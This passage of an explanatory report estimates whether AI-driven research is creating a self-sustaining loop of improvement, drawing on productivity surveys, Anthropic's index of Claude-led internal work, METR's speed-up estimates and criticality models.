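That would delay an explosion of general ability more than prevent it, if the system could eventually get the contact it needs. A narrow system might also discover a way for models to learn from much less experience, which would quickly help in other areas. The high correlations between benchmark scores suggest that narrow and broad skills have risen together so far, but developers were working on both.

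### Estimating the strength of the loop

To find out how strong the loop is now, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* multiplies three quantities:

strength = (growth in efficiency / growth in research effort) × effort gained per point × points gained from efficiency

Points are measured on Epoch's index, and a strength above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. The first quantity equals λ/β when growth is steady. The paper sets it at 1 because, by one estimate, algorithms became three times as efficient each year while staff and computing power at AI companies also roughly tripled. The third quantity is about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For the product of the three quantities to exceed 1, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

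The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. If those 16 points multiplied productivity by four, each point multiplied it by about 1.09, a gain of 9%. Reaching the threshold on average would have required a speed-up of more than nine times over the same 16 points.

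According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and there is good reason to distrust surveys of this kind. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and found that a staff survey at the company provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

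However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. According to the paper, the effect of each point is probably rising.

The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. The threefold annual gain in efficiency covers only the first stage of training, and the paper's estimate for all stages together is tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew faster than the rate assumed in the paper, each unit of effort achieved less, and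 the threshold should be higher.

A different method suggests a smaller effect. Older estimates imply that one extra point is worth between 15% and 30% more AI workers of the same quality. If AI workers account for only part of the cost of research, the gain in total effort is proportionally smaller. Even at 30%, that gain would reach 15% only if running AI workers made up at least half of all research spending. Companies don't publish this share, but according to the paper it is probably still low.

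Some direct evidence comes from outside the companies. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already refined heavily, and the models made only small contributions.

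*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot picks very fast at first but stops being useful once those branches are bare, however many robots the farmer buys. A taller robot would start another quick harvest. The contest therefore suggests that adding more agents of the same quality will soon bring diminishing returns, but it is weaker evidence of what better agents could achieve.

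### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In over 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated, which means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

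All of these figures come from Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement. Anthropic used the same procedure throughout, so the rise since February is more informative than the exact percentage, but a model that overrates AI's part in the work would distort both.

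The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. If all tasks took equally long and had to be done one after another, doing 26% of them instantly would make the work only 1.35 times as fast. Quicker collaboration on the other tasks could add a much larger speedup, or checking what Claude did could use up the time saved.

METR later tried to measure the speed itself, using internal data that Anthropic shared. It concluded, as thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to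 2.8. About six weeks earlier, in the document it released with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

The result depends on which models are in the data. With only public models, one could argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Including scores for Anthropic's unreleased models makes a lasting increase in pace look more likely.

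METR thinks that AI's part in the research probably caused most of the increase, although other causes were important in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. If so, research sped up more than the index did. For example, if computing power had supplied half of the earlier gains and continued to add the same amount each year, everything else must have improved 2.8 times as fast for the total to rise 1.9 times as fast. METR also saw no sign of a serious shortage of computing power, data or ideas in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible shortages had changed several times as it received more information.

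This is the best evidence so far that the loop has a large effect, and it is stronger than the survey behind the 9% estimate. But a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Suppose people supply one unit of progress per round, and each unit of progress lets AI add half a unit in the next round (in Fermi's terms, k is 0.5). The pace then rises towards 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units per round, twice what people would achieve alone, and levels off.

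*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a number like k that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. In its model, progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and a system can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. To tell rapid progress from self-amplifying progress, researchers would need to know whether the speed-up keeps growing after they allow for extra staff and computing power. METR had access to much of the data for such a test, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might hold progress back.
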